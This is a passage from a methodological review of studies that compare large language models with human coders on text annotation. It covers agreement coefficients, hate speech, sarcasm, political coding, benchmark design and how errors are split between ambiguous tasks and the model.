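The students' alpha with the researcher was lower than the models', at 0.25 for affect and 0.16 for judgement, but the values are not directly comparable. The team calculated the students' alpha across two students and the researcher together, so disagreement between the students lowers it. The models' values come from pairs of one model and the researcher. A fair comparison would pair each student with the researcher.

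### Hate speech and cross-rater reliability

Agreement on hate speech was much lower in a second study, *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?* (Piot, Otero and colleagues, 2025), which used the same coefficient as Wang and colleagues and a similar reference. The study compared three small models with the majority label on 39,148 posts from one Spanish and two English collections, where three people had labelled each post. Mistral Nemo reached a kappa of about 0.3 on each collection. Llama 3.1 8B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 stayed at or below 0.05.

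The same Llama model had a kappa of 0.38 for hate speech in the election study. Different posts may account for some of that gap, but the set-up also differed. Piot and colleagues compressed the models to save memory, allowed only a one-word answer and gave no definition of hate speech. In one of their English collections, people had distinguished hate speech from merely offensive language, and the researchers counted the offensive posts as "not hate". Without a definition, the models could not infer from the prompt where people had drawn that line.

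The study also asks whether kappa is too strict for a category on which people legitimately differ. Its alternative is cross-rater reliability, which treats the people and the models as two groups that each carried out the same annotation project. The calculation has two steps. Cross-kappa works like ordinary kappa, but it counts only pairs made up of one person and one model:

cross-kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement between people and models / disagreement expected by chance)

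If the members of a group disagree among themselves, they can't all match the other group, so the second step adjusts for agreement within each group:

normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(agreement among people × agreement among models)

For example, if cross-kappa is 0.12 and agreement is 0.5 among people and 0.2 among models, the normalised value is 0.12 / √(0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.38. A value of 1 would mean that, once random noise is removed, the two groups' average labels rise and fall together from post to post.

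The normalised values were 0.36 for the Spanish collection and 0.41 for both English ones. Piot and colleagues conclude that the models partly capture human patterns of labelling but remain below human reliability. This conclusion needs care because the formula divides by the agreement among the models, which averaged only 0.17 to 0.24. For the same cross-kappa, lower agreement among the models therefore gives a higher score. That makes sense if the models' disagreements are random noise, but here they were largely systematic, since Nemo flagged far too many posts and the other two flagged too few. The result also depends on the choice of coefficient. A pooled version of kappa for the three models was slightly negative on the English collections, which would make the square root in the formula undefined.

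Combining these models' labels by majority vote, instead of picking one model, gave labels that agreed with the human majority barely more than expected by chance (kappa of 0.02 to 0.07), because two poor models outvoted the better one. Voting gave a small gain on the election posts, where all six models had some skill.

The study found that Nemo was more promising for ranking hate-speech classifiers. Rankings based on its labels correlated at 0.95 or more with rankings based on human labels. However, Piot and colleagues simulated the classifiers by flipping human labels at random, so their errors had no pattern that Nemo could share. Real classifiers may well make the same mistakes as the model used to evaluate them.

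### Sentiment, political leaning, emotional intensity and sarcasm

*Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis* (Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues, 2025) covered four more categories. Thirty-three people, mostly academics with doctorates, rated 100 short sentences on five-point scales, 25 per category. Seven models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, rated the same sentences three times each. GPT-4o also rated them with a prompt that told it to play three raters debating each other.

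Alpha was 0.95 for sentiment and 0.25 for sarcasm, both among the people and among the models. For emotional intensity it was 0.65 among the people and 0.85 among the models, and for political leaning it was 0.55 and 0.80. These figures don't measure agreement between people and models, because the models could agree perfectly with one another and still label every political sentence differently from the people.

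Bojić and colleagues compared the average ratings given by people and models. People rated emotional intensity higher than the models did (3.44 against 3.19), and the averages for the other three categories did not differ significantly. Similar averages are weak evidence of agreement, because two raters can have the same average while disagreeing about every sentence. Gemini's mean rating for political leaning was 2.75, close to the human mean of 2.87, but its ratings of the same sentences in three runs were so inconsistent that the reliability coefficient was negative (−0.41).

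The low alpha for sarcasm may be partly due to the choice of sentences. The sentiment sentences ranged from "I hate everything about this product" to "I absolutely love this place!", and their ratings covered the whole scale. The sarcasm ratings varied much less, and Llama 3.1 70B gave nearly every sentence a 4. A narrow spread of ratings lowers alpha, much as a rare category lowers kappa.

### GPT-4o on student messages and GPT-4 on emotions

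Some of the highest agreement coefficients come from GPT-4o, a model that has since been superseded. In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it to sort 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT logs of 36 undergraduates. They compared its labels with human ones for 100 messages in each of five categories, and kappa ranged from 0.75 to 0.91. Kappa was highest for language use, which covers requests such as "write this more professionally", and lowest for the way ChatGPT responded, for example by apologising or stating a limitation.

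These categories mostly describe what a message does, and the preparation was unusually thorough. Two researchers developed the codebook on 1,882 messages, and whenever they disagreed, they rewrote the definition until they agreed. Sampling by category may also have raised kappa, since balanced test sets tend to raise it.

In *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models*, Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues (2024) evaluated GPT-4's emotion labels without assuming that the human labels were right. They had GPT-4 label 500 texts from each of three datasets, which had between seven and 28 possible labels, and excluded the texts on which GPT-4 and the dataset gave identical labels. For the remaining 990 texts, 59 new crowd workers rated the accuracy of both labels without knowing which was which. The workers placed 24.3% of the human labels and 15.1% of GPT-4's in the inaccurate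 half of the scale, and preferred GPT-4's label in 62% of their votes.

The two percentages cover only texts on which the labels differed, so they are not error rates for the whole datasets. The evaluators also often disagreed with each other. Even on texts whose emotion they felt confident about, all three preferred the same source only 40.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. One of the datasets consists of people's descriptions of times they had felt a particular emotion, so its "human" labels reflect what the writers reported feeling. The evaluators still preferred GPT-4's label in 61% of votes. They were judging how well a label fits the words, and someone who was angry can write a description that reads as sad. In that dataset, GPT-4 labelled anger as sadness 260 times and sadness as anger only 27 times.

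A newer model has done well on some related categories. *r/ADHD* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to find themes in Reddit posts about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and time management. The model's labels were compared with those of three researchers on 30 posts, and alpha was reported for each theme that appeared in at least three posts. Alpha was 0.90 for "digital task avoidance", 0.88 for "emotional consequences" (such as guilt over lost time), 0.67 for "social co-regulation" (seeking support from other people) and 0.64 for "digital disengagement failure".

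These values overstate the model's agreement with people where it does badly, because the team counted it as a fourth coder, and three of the six pairs among four coders include only people. If the reported alpha is roughly the average of human–human and human–model agreement, doubling it and subtracting the alpha for the people alone gives an estimate of human–model agreement.

| Theme | Three people | Three people and GPT-5.4 | Estimate for GPT-5.4 with a person |
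|---|---|---|---|
| Digital task avoidance | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Emotional consequences | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Social co-regulation | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Digital disengagement failure | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.42 |

The estimates are rough because each theme occurred in only three to six of the posts. A plausible explanation for the weakest result is that the codebook separates disengagement failure from task avoidance by whether the writer had a specific task in mind, which a post about hours of scrolling may not make clear.

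### Why ContentBench reports 97–99%

On ContentBench, Haman's benchmark, the best inexpensive models match the reference label on 97% to 99% of posts. This is raw agreement, but correcting for chance would change little. Half of the 1,000 posts are spread evenly over five categories, and on that half, 99% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.99.

The scores are high mainly because the posts are clear. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them, with instructions to make each one easy for a human reader to interpret but difficult for a standard classifier. Haman kept a post only if those two models and Claude Opus 4.1, labelling independently, gave it the same label. In the balanced half, the label also had to match the category the post was written to represent. The three models agreed on 500 of 518 candidates in that half, so the filter removed few posts. Most were clear from the start because,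 unlike posts on real platforms, they were written to fit a category.

No human panel produced the labels, so the 97–99% measures how well cheap models reproduce the judgement of expensive ones on clear cases. Similarities between models from the same company may raise some scores slightly. Six of the ten best models come from Google, whose Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote half of the posts and was one of the three judges.

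The other 500 posts are all sarcastic, and Haman selected them because GPT-3.5 Turbo had misread them. With the 100 sarcastic posts in the balanced half, they make up 60% of the benchmark, so a program that always answered "sarcastic critique" would score 60%. The results for each category are therefore more informative than the overall score. In the balanced half, the 59 models recognised on average between 93% and 96% of the posts in each of the other four categories, but only 52% of the sarcastic ones. A quarter of the models recognised at most 14% of the sarcastic posts, and another quarter recognised at least 92.5%. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal for sarcasm, which is an exception to the usual pattern.

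### Which categories get high agreement

Four of the studies report a chance-corrected coefficient between each model and a human reference.

| Study | Models | Texts | Human reference | Agreement by category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammari and colleagues | GPT-4o | 100 student messages per category | Labels from researchers' shared codebook | Kappa: language use 0.91, content generation 0.85, student–ChatGPT interaction 0.83, information seeking 0.81, ChatGPT's responses 0.75 |
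| Wang and colleagues | Six, up to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,000 election posts | Majority of three crowd workers | Kappa: conspiracy 0.56–0.62, hate speech 0.28–0.46, speculation 0.26–0.37, satire 0.17–0.26 (possible misprint) |
| Imamovic and colleagues | Three open models | 440 sentences from talks | One senior researcher | Alpha: affect 0.37–0.47, appreciation 0.30–0.33, judgement 0.23–0.33 |
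| Piot and colleagues | Three small, compressed models | 39,148 posts in three collections | Majority of three annotators | Kappa: hate speech −0.02 to 0.34 |

Category frequency does not explain the order. In the election posts, hate speech and satire were about equally rare (each model flagged between 4% and 9% of posts for either), but kappa was clearly higher for hate speech. Speculation was the most common category and had one of the lowest kappa values.

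A better predictor of agreement is whether the text alone is enough to decide the label. A message shows directly that someone is asking to have a paragraph reworded, and text usually shows when a writer is alleging a secret plot or naming an emotion. Satire and sarcasm depend on what the writer meant. Wang and colleagues define speculation as circulating unverified claims for political advantage, and a post rarely shows whether anyone has verified its claim or why the writer shared it. Agreement is also lower when two categories are similar, such as judgement and appreciation, or hate speech and offensive language.

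This explanation rests on comparisons within each study, where the texts and the reference labels stay the same. Comparisons between rows of the table are much less reliable. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.91 on language use and 0.34 on speculation, but the language-use labels came from researchers who had refined their codebook together, and the speculation labels came from crowd workers who had read a few lines of definition. It is unclear how much of the difference would remain if both studies had used the same kind of coder. Similarly, an alpha of 0.47 with one linguist does not imply less agreement than a kappa of 0.60 with a majority vote, because the vote has already averaged out some individual error.

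For the same reason, GPT-5.4's results on the ADHD posts do not show that it labels better than GPT-4o. Both models would have to label the same texts to show that. ContentBench allows such a comparison between older models. On its balanced half, GPT-3.5 Turbo matched 79.6% of the labels and the best inexpensive models of 2025 matched about 99%. That is a large improvement on clear cases, but the benchmark cannot measure progress on borderline posts because it has none.

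## Are models as reliable as human coders?

In a 2026 study of 14 labelling tasks, recent models agreed with human coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other. This does not establish that the models were as accurate as the coders. The study is still better evidence than two well-known early studies, which concluded that language models labelled political texts better than people did. Both early studies tested models that are now several generations old, and each measured something narrower than its title suggests.

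### Early claims that models beat people

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with crowd workers on 6,183 tweets and news articles. Trained political science students supplied the reference labels for relevance, topic, stance and framing. The model matched the students about 25 percentage points more often than the crowd workers did. This comparison excluded every text on which the students disagreed, so it covered only the clearer cases. Even where the model beat the crowd workers, its accuracy was sometimes low. It was right only 59% of the time when deciding whether tweets from 2023 were about content moderation, a yes/no question.

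The study also reports an "intercoder agreement" of 91% to 97% for ChatGPT, compared with 79% for the trained coders. ChatGPT's figure is the agreement between two runs of the same model, so it measures consistency, and an annotator who always repeated the same mistakes would score 100%.

Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, compared GPT-4 with three researchers who had PhDs in political science or related fields. The task was to guess whether a Democrat or a Republican had written each of 500 Twitter messages by US politicians. GPT-4 was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 83.0% for the experts on average and 86.0% for their majority vote. Two of the three experts and eight of ten crowd workers guessed that a Democrat had written a message praising Down Syndrome Awareness Month. GPT-4 correctly chose Republican and, when asked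 why, mentioned the party's opposition to abortion.

Törnberg could show that the experts were wrong because a politician's party is a matter of record. No such record could have settled a disagreement between the experts and GPT-4 about whether the message was emotive. The result shows that GPT-4 was good at inferring a fact from indirect clues, which is useful for annotation, but it does not show that the model was better than the experts at assigning subjective labels.

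### Fourteen tasks with identical codebooks

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the political scientists Kentaro Nakamura, Jing Ling Tan and George Yean compare how often models agree with people with how often people agree with each other, which avoids the need for a correct answer. They took 13 articles from three leading political science journals and added one on a concept chosen for its difficulty, the framing of climate change as a security threat. For each article, they chose one concept, drew 100 texts at random from the original collection and asked a yes/no question about each.

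Thirteen models labelled the texts, from Mistral 7B (released in May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026). The three authors, all doctoral students, labelled the same texts independently. They did not train together or discuss difficult cases, because that would have given them information the models lacked. 165 crowd workers also labelled 20 texts each from one task.

All annotators used the same codebook for a given task. Most of the original studies had not published their codebooks, so the authors had GPT-5.5 draft one from each article and then corrected it against the article. They told the model to write a definition of at most ten words and equally short rules for "yes", "no" and borderline cases. The codebooks also contain keywords and a summary of the article and its data.

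The table gives the agreement among the three coders for each task.

| Concept | Texts | Alpha | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | Messages from an election experiment | 0.87 | 99% |
| Taxes | Survey answers about climate action | 0.75 | 93% |
| Fiscal policy | World Bank loan conditions | 0.73 | 88% |
| Finance | European Parliament summaries | 0.64 | 86% |
| Moral rhetoric | Party manifestos | 0.46 | 85% |
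| Climate security | United Nations speeches | 0.43 | 87% |
| Gun control | Gun-lobby editorials and readers' letters | 0.41 | 72% |
| Western dysfunction | Descriptions of state-media videos | 0.39 | 89% |
| Fund allocation | Speeches at Indian village assemblies | 0.38 | 85% |
| Commercial issues | Interviews with US diplomats | 0.37 | 90% |
| Art of rulership | Historical advice books for rulers | 0.36 | 75% |
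| Adversary's domestic politics | Advice to US leaders in Cold War crises | 0.27 | 64% |
| Smoking-ban enforcement | Newspaper paragraphs | 0.22 | 70% |
| Emotive rhetoric | Parliamentary speeches | −0.02 | 53% |

The coders agreed on emotive rhetoric no more often than expected by chance. In one of the speeches they disagreed on, a minister thanks a colleague for "such an effective campaign". Praise can appeal to emotion, but in Parliament it is also routine courtesy, and the codebook has no rule for it.

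Nakamura and colleagues compared each model with each coder separately, so a majority vote did not raise the models' agreement by smoothing out differences between coders. In the seven tasks where the coders agreed most, their average alpha with one another was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven tasks, the coders averaged 0.28 with one another, and the same 12 models averaged between 0.29 and 0.44 with them.

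In the less reliable tasks, these models agreed with people slightly or considerably more than people agreed with each other. This can happen if a model makes fewer random errors than the coders, as the majority label did in the three-coder example. It can also happen if the coders interpret a vague codebook differently and the model's interpretation falls between theirs. The averages don't show which explanation applies.

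The models may still fall short of people on the more reliable tasks, since an alpha of 0.47 is well below 0.61. Nakamura and colleagues did not set a margin like the one in the alternative annotator test, so their conclusion that the models are "comparable" to people is a judgement about averages.

### The same texts divide people and models

To see where the disagreements occurred, the researchers set aside one coder at a time and measured how often the models matched that coder. They called a text clear if the other two coders agreed on it and ambiguous if they did not. In the more reliable tasks, the 13 models' average match rate fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. In the less reliable tasks, it fell from about 0.81 to 0.65.

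With only two labels, the label from the coder set aside always determines the majority on a contested text. The 0.66 is therefore the rate at which models agreed with a two-to-one majority. This is somewhat better than the 0.5 expected from random guessing, but it means the models chose the minority label about a third of the time.

The models also disagreed with one another more on the texts that divided the coders. The study measures disagreement among the models with Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer "yes". This is the probability that two models drawn at random from the 13, with replacement, give different labels. In the more reliable tasks, it averaged 0.075 when the three coders were unanimous and 0.250 when they split. The averages were similar in the less reliable tasks, at 0.085 and 0.239.

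This pattern suggests that the models' errors are related to the difficulties people face. The paper attributes it to ambiguity in the text or the codebook. That fits the example of parliamentary courtesies, though some texts may be hard for people and models for different reasons. For example, a long passage may tire a person, and a small model may not know an obscure reference.

### Crowd workers agreed less with the coders

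Each crowd worker labelled 20 texts from one task: the ten on which the models had agreed most and the ten on which they had agreed least. On these texts, the average alpha with the three coders was 0.20 for crowd workers and 0.33 for models, as the researchers had predicted in their preregistration. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.03 to 0.23. The models agreed with the coders more than the crowd workers did in 11 of the 14 tasks. The clearest exception was Western dysfunction, where alpha was 0.43 for crowd workers and 0.22 for models.

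This result supports the conclusion that Gilardi and colleagues drew from GPT-3.5 Turbo, this time with newer models and without excluding the texts on which coders disagreed. But the size of the gap should not be applied to ordinary collections, because choosing texts by the models' agreement removes most of their isolated mistakes from the easy half and fills the other half with texts on which they disagree.

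Crowd workers with more education or more interest in the news agreed slightly more with the coders, but the association was no longer distinguishable from zero once the researchers accounted for which task each worker had received.

### A clearer codebook raised agreement

One of the hardest tasks was to decide whether advice to US leaders during a Cold War crisis dealt mainly with the adversary's domestic politics or with military matters. One author wrote a more detailed codebook for it, and the coders and models relabelled the same 100 texts. The coders' alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Agreement with the coders also rose for most of the recent models, several of which reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse, perhaps because they had trouble applying the longer instructions.

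The coders' improvement may overstate the effect of the codebook, since they had already read the texts once and one of them had written the new rules. The crowd workers provide a better test because the researchers randomly assigned each of them one version. On the 20 texts they labelled, alpha among the workers was 0.05 with the old codebook and 0.36 with the new one. Their raw agreement with the three coders rose from 60% to 66%, an increase that could be due to chance.

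It is harder to say which change to the codebook helped. Nakamura and colleagues describe clearer definitions and more explicit rules, but the definition and rules are almost the same in the two versions in their appendix. The main visible difference is that the new version includes four example texts, two political and two military. If the appendix shows the original version correctly, the examples probably account for most of the improvement.

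### How strong is the human benchmark?

In 11 of the 14 tasks, the coders' alpha was below 0.67, the level under which Krippendorff would discount the data. These coders did not practise on sample texts or resolve differences before the main work, as coders normally do, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. They were also testing their own hypotheses. A model that matches these coders may therefore fall short of a well-trained team.

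The authors made several checks in response. They had labels from the original researchers' coders for negative campaigning, gun control and the adversary's domestic politics, and found no sign that they disagreed with those labels more often than with one another.

They also repeated the comparison on three other datasets that came with detailed codebooks written by the original researchers, because codebooks drafted by GPT-5.5 might suit models, and GPT-5.5 in particular, better than people. The table shows alpha for some of the strongest models on 100 texts from each dataset.

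| Task | Human benchmark | Models with the original coders |
|---|---|---|
| Economic, social or other policy in British manifestos | 0.45 among six original coders | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6: about 0.44 |
| Nostalgia in European manifestos | 0.56 among four original coders | GPT-5.5: 0.54; Gemma 3 27B: 0.57 |
| Twelve types of political violence in Pakistan | 0.46 between the three students and the original label | GPT-5.5: 0.64; Claude Opus 4.6: 0.67 |

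The three students agreed with one another about as well as the original teams had, with an alpha of 0.51 on policy areas and 0.55 on nostalgia. This is fairly good evidence against the objection that the students set too low a standard, at least for these two tasks. Weaker models did not consistently reach the human level. The age of the datasets may also have contributed to the strong results, because models may have been trained on public labels. Haman raises this risk about public datasets in general.

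In the last check, five specialists with PhDs, two for climate security and three for World Bank fiscal policy, labelled the same 20 texts per task as the crowd workers. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on the easy texts, where models had agreed most, and 60% of the time on the hard ones, where models had agreed least. They agreed with the models about as often as with the students, roughly 90% of the time on the easy texts and 56% on the hard ones. Expertise did not seem to resolve the difficult cases. Oddly, the specialists matched the crowd workers more often on the hard texts, 66% of the time. With only ten hard texts per task, this could easily be chance, but it gives no reason to think the students or the models came closest to the experts' reading.

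Small samples also make the main results less precise for any particular task. For example, with two balanced labels and 80% raw agreement, a sample of 100 texts gives alpha a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.16. Averaging over seven tasks makes the overall comparison more precise, but a researcher measuring one concept still has to test the model on that concept.

### Equal agreement does not mean equal errors

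Nakamura and colleagues show that models and people agree at similar rates and have trouble with many of the same texts. Neither result rules out that a model consistently applies a label more often than people do. Suppose two coders each label 50 of 100 comments toxic, and each flags ten that the other does not. A model flags all 60 comments that either coder flagged, plus ten more. The model then disagrees with each coder on 20 comments, as the coders do with each other, and kappa is 0.6 for every pair. But the model labels 70% of the comments toxic, while each coder labels 50%.

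People and models may also do worse on different texts. In *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025), annotators devised their own labels instead of choosing from a list. Models stayed closer to the reference on easy sentences, which people tended to overcomplicate, while people did better on difficult sentences, though inconsistently. Inventing labels is a different task from applying a codebook, so this is only weak evidence that the errors differ.

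If people and models misread a text in the same way, for example by taking sarcasm literally, their agreement would still look like success. A ten-word definition could cause such an error by leaving out part of the original concept. Models can also share a bias because they learned from overlapping text, so *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) treats agreement among models as evidence of reliability but not of accuracy. The comparisons with the original coders and the specialists reduce this concern for five of the 14 tasks. For the other nine, the study's only labels from outside the team came from crowd workers who used the same codebooks.

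High agreement among human coders also does not mean high agreement with models for every kind of material. Research that Haman reviews found that models fell far short on ethnographic texts, even on features that people coded consistently.

### Event coding: useful assistants, poor replacements

In all 14 tasks, the annotator answered one question about one text. Many coding projects require more. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models on the work behind the Global Terrorism Database, whose staff sort news reports into separate events and then record each one's details. The tests mainly used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

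Experts grouped 500 news documents into 371 sets, one for each event. GPT-4o mini compared the documents in pairs and judged whether both described the same event. It reproduced 105 of the experts' sets exactly, while the database's existing method, which compares the words in documents, reproduced 12. When the researchers had the model split news digests into single events beforehand, it reproduced 203 sets, with an F1 score of 0.63, but still failed to reproduce almost half.

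The model was more useful for recording details such as the country, the weapon and the number of people killed. Experts who could see its suggestions worked 25% faster. They accepted its answer for the country 92% of the time and for the exact location 40% of the time. People may accept a suggestion simply because they see it, so Gu and colleagues also compared the model's answers with those of experts who had not seen them. Agreement between the model and these experts did not differ significantly from agreement between human teams. On this step, the study's results are therefore consistent with those of the 14-task comparison.

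The models often filled in details that the reports did not contain. In a separate test of eight models, most gave the correct answer in such cases, "not available", only about a quarter of the time. Larger and newer models had similar rates, including 27% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 24% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An invented casualty count is a serious error in a database of attacks, and an average agreement score can easily hide it.

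Part of the problem was that the models received short questions without the codebook, whose rules the staff had learned through weeks of supervised practice. For example, the codebook counts an assassination with explosives as an assassination, while the model tended to call it a bombing. Adding definitions to the prompt improved results on several variables. GPT-5.5's alpha of 0.64 on political violence in Pakistan suggests that newer models can apply such rules fairly well when they have them. But human coders had already separated and summarized the events in that test, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 could separate them itself, a task at which GPT-4o mini failed.

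## How much of the error comes from texts and definitions on which people also disagree?

For offensive language, most of the error probably comes from texts and definitions on which people also disagree. In *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 12 models label 10,753 tweets that five trained annotators had each labelled as offensive or not. The annotators split three to two on only 28% of the tweets, but the published accuracy figures imply that these tweets accounted for 58% of GPT-4o's errors. One changed vote on such a tweet would have reversed the majority label, so disagreeing with that label is weak evidence that the model is wrong.

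People disagree for several reasons, though, and not all of them excuse the model.

### Four reasons for disagreement

Some texts support more than one reading. When annotators had to classify the post "Imagine being upset over who someone loves" as positive or negative, 60% chose negative. The writer criticises intolerant people, which sounds negative, but also defends love, which sounds positive. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) use the post as an example of when a model should state low confidence.

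A vague codebook leaves each coder to decide what a label covers. Imamovic and colleagues concluded from their study of TED talks that guidelines must state whether coders should label explicit evaluation, implied evaluation or both. Otherwise, one coder might label "the train arrived three hours late" as a complaint and another might treat it as a plain fact. Annotators in the study labelled whole sentences, so the team could not tell which words each annotator had reacted to. The higher agreement under the revised Cold War codebook suggests that vagueness is the easiest cause of disagreement to remove.

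Annotators may also understand a text the same way but judge it by different values. One tweet in the offensive-language collection praises a user for exposing Black Lives Matter as a cult. Two of the five annotators called it offensive. The tweet's meaning is plain, so the disagreement probably reflects what the annotators thought of the movement. A stricter codebook could make them agree, but only by choosing one standard of offence over another.

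A human slip is a label that the coder would withdraw after a second look. For example, according to one sentence about the death penalty, lower murder rates in places without it are "not evidence of the failure of deterrence". A tired coder who missed the "not" would label this as an argument against the death penalty, when it is an argument for it. Here the human annotators read the sentence correctly and GPT-4 got it wrong.

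A split vote alone does not show which of these causes produced it. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) treats a text as strongly contested only if at least two annotators reject the majority label. This reduces the influence of slips, because two people are less likely than one to be careless about the same text.

### Errors on clear and contested tweets

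The table shows how accuracy fell as the annotators' agreement fell.

| Vote of the five annotators | Tweets | GPT-3.5 matches majority | GPT-4o matches majority | Share of GPT-4o's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 4,535 | 79% | 94% | 13% |
| 4–1 | 3,156 | 62% | 81% | 29% |
| 3–2 | 3,062 | 54% | 60% | 58% |

When the five annotators split three to two on a tweet, 60% of them match the majority, the same rate as GPT-4o. When they split four to one, 80% match it, compared with 81% for GPT-4o. The comparison favours the annotators, because each one's own vote counts towards the majority. GPT-4o did worse than the annotators only on the unanimous tweets, where its label differed from all five of theirs 6% of the time. Those 270 or so tweets are the clearest evidence of errors by the model.

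However, ambiguity does not explain all of the models' errors on contested tweets. The models leaned towards "offensive", whereas if they had been guessing, they would have erred equally in both directions. Lu and colleagues report an accuracy of only 46% on tweets that three of five annotators had called inoffensive.

Better models gained accuracy mainly on the tweets that annotators agreed on. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, accuracy rose by 15 percentage points on unanimous tweets and by 6 on the most contested ones. From the small to the large version of Llama 3, it rose by 6 and 3 points respectively. These models are now old, but *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, which tested models up to GPT-5.5, also found that disagreement between models and people was concentrated in texts on which people disagree with each other.

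### Xu and colleagues' error decomposition

In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to estimate how much of a model's error is due to the task. Their method applies to labels on an ordered scale and classifies errors by both size and source.

The size of an error is the distance between the annotator's label and the reference label. If the reference is 2 on a scale from 1 to 4, a label of 1 or 3 is a boundary error, meaning that the annotator confused neighbouring levels. An error of two or more steps, such as a label of 4, is a conceptual error. Xu and colleagues consider conceptual errors more harmful because the annotator may have misunderstood what the scale measures.

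To estimate the source, the researchers ask people who did not help to create the reference labels to label some of the same texts with the same codebook. Let h be the share of texts on which these people make a certain type of error, and m the share on which the model makes it. The method divides the model's errors as follows:

task-driven error = h × m / (h + m)

model-specific error = m − task-driven error

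Suppose people make boundary errors on 10% of the texts and the model makes them on 40%. The task-driven part of the model's error rate is then 0.10 × 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.08, and the remaining 0.32 is attributed to the model. The calculation for conceptual errors is the same.

Xu and colleagues applied this to four education tasks, using 150 texts per task, with equal numbers from every level of the scale. The human error rates come from two graduate students in education, whose agreement with each other is shown in the table.

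| Task | Levels | Students' alpha | Boundary errors if wrong labels were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify learning objectives by Bloom's taxonomy, from recall to more complex thinking | 6 | 0.87 | 33% |
| Classify a tutor's teaching moves | 4 | 0.71 | 50% |
| Rate how far a teacher builds on a student's remark | 3 | 0.63 | 67% |
| Rate the grammar of language learners' sentences | 4 | 0.60 | 50% |

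GPT-5 matched more of the reference labels than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks. Task-driven error differed by less than one percentage point between the two models, so nearly all of the improvement came from lower model-specific error. Changing the prompt had a similar effect. Xu and colleagues tried five prompting strategies and optimised the prompts with up to 300 labelled examples, but task-driven error stayed about the same. They conclude that better models and prompts do little to reduce errors caused by ambiguity in the task.

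### Why the task-driven part barely moves

Part of this stability comes from the formula. If h is 0.10 and the model's error rate falls from 0.40 to 0.30, the task-driven part falls only from 0.080 to 0.075. The other 9.5 points of the 10-point drop count as improvement by the model, whichever texts it improved on.

The method uses only overall error rates, so it cannot take into account which texts were mislabeled. Suppose the students mislabel 10 of 100 texts. The older model mislabels 40, including those 10, and the newer model mislabels 30, but none of those 10. The newer model has eliminated every error shared with the students, yet the task-driven part has fallen by only half a point. The opposite problem arises when a model makes exactly the same 10 errors as the students. The formula then assigns only half of them to the task, although one would expect all of them to count as task-driven.

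The task-driven part changes more when people make many errors. With h at 0.30, the same improvement in the model would lower that part from 0.171 to 0.150. A change of less than one point therefore means that the human error rate was low or that the model's error rate changed little. Such a change doesn't show whether GPT-5 still had trouble with the texts that confuse people.

The human error rates are also imprecise, because the main results use only 20 texts per task. If two students make 4 errors in 40 labels, the 95% confidence interval for their error rate is about 4% to 23%. For a model with an error rate of 40%, the task-driven part could then be from 4% to 15%. Xu and colleagues found similar patterns with 30 and 40 texts, which somewhat reduces this concern. They trained the students, set no time limit and encouraged breaks, but any remaining slips count as ambiguity in the task.

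The conclusion may well still be right. The results on offensive tweets support it more directly, because they report the gains from better models separately for clear and contested texts. Xu and colleagues could run a similar check by counting the texts on which both the students and the model differ from the reference.

The distinction between boundary and conceptual errors is probably the more useful part of the method. On the teacher–student task, where people mostly made boundary errors, adding 200 labelled examples to the prompt optimisation improved GPT's accuracy substantially. On the tutoring task, where people mostly made conceptual errors, better prompts hardly helped. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest adding examples when boundary errors dominate and rewriting the definitions when conceptual errors do. This advice rests on only four tasks, and their scales have different numbers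 of levels, which complicates the comparison. If wrong labels were chosen at random, two-thirds would be one step away from the right label on a three-level scale, but only a third would be on a six-level scale.

### When the human label is wrong

Both analyses take the reference labels as given. Some apparent model errors are actually faulty human labels, as two studies found by checking them.

*A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues, 2025) examined 200 sentences about the minimum wage. Seven crowd workers had labelled each one as an argument for, an argument against or no argument. Labels from GPT-4o and o3-mini, two older OpenAI models, differed from the dataset's on 46 distinct sentences, and the researchers reviewed all of them.

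| | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the dataset | 31 | 35 |
| Model right, human label wrong | 13 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 4 |
| Model wrong, human label right | 17 | 21 |

GPT-4o was often right because it chose "no argument" more readily. Many of the sentences sounded argumentative but, outside their original discussion, did not show which side the writer was on.

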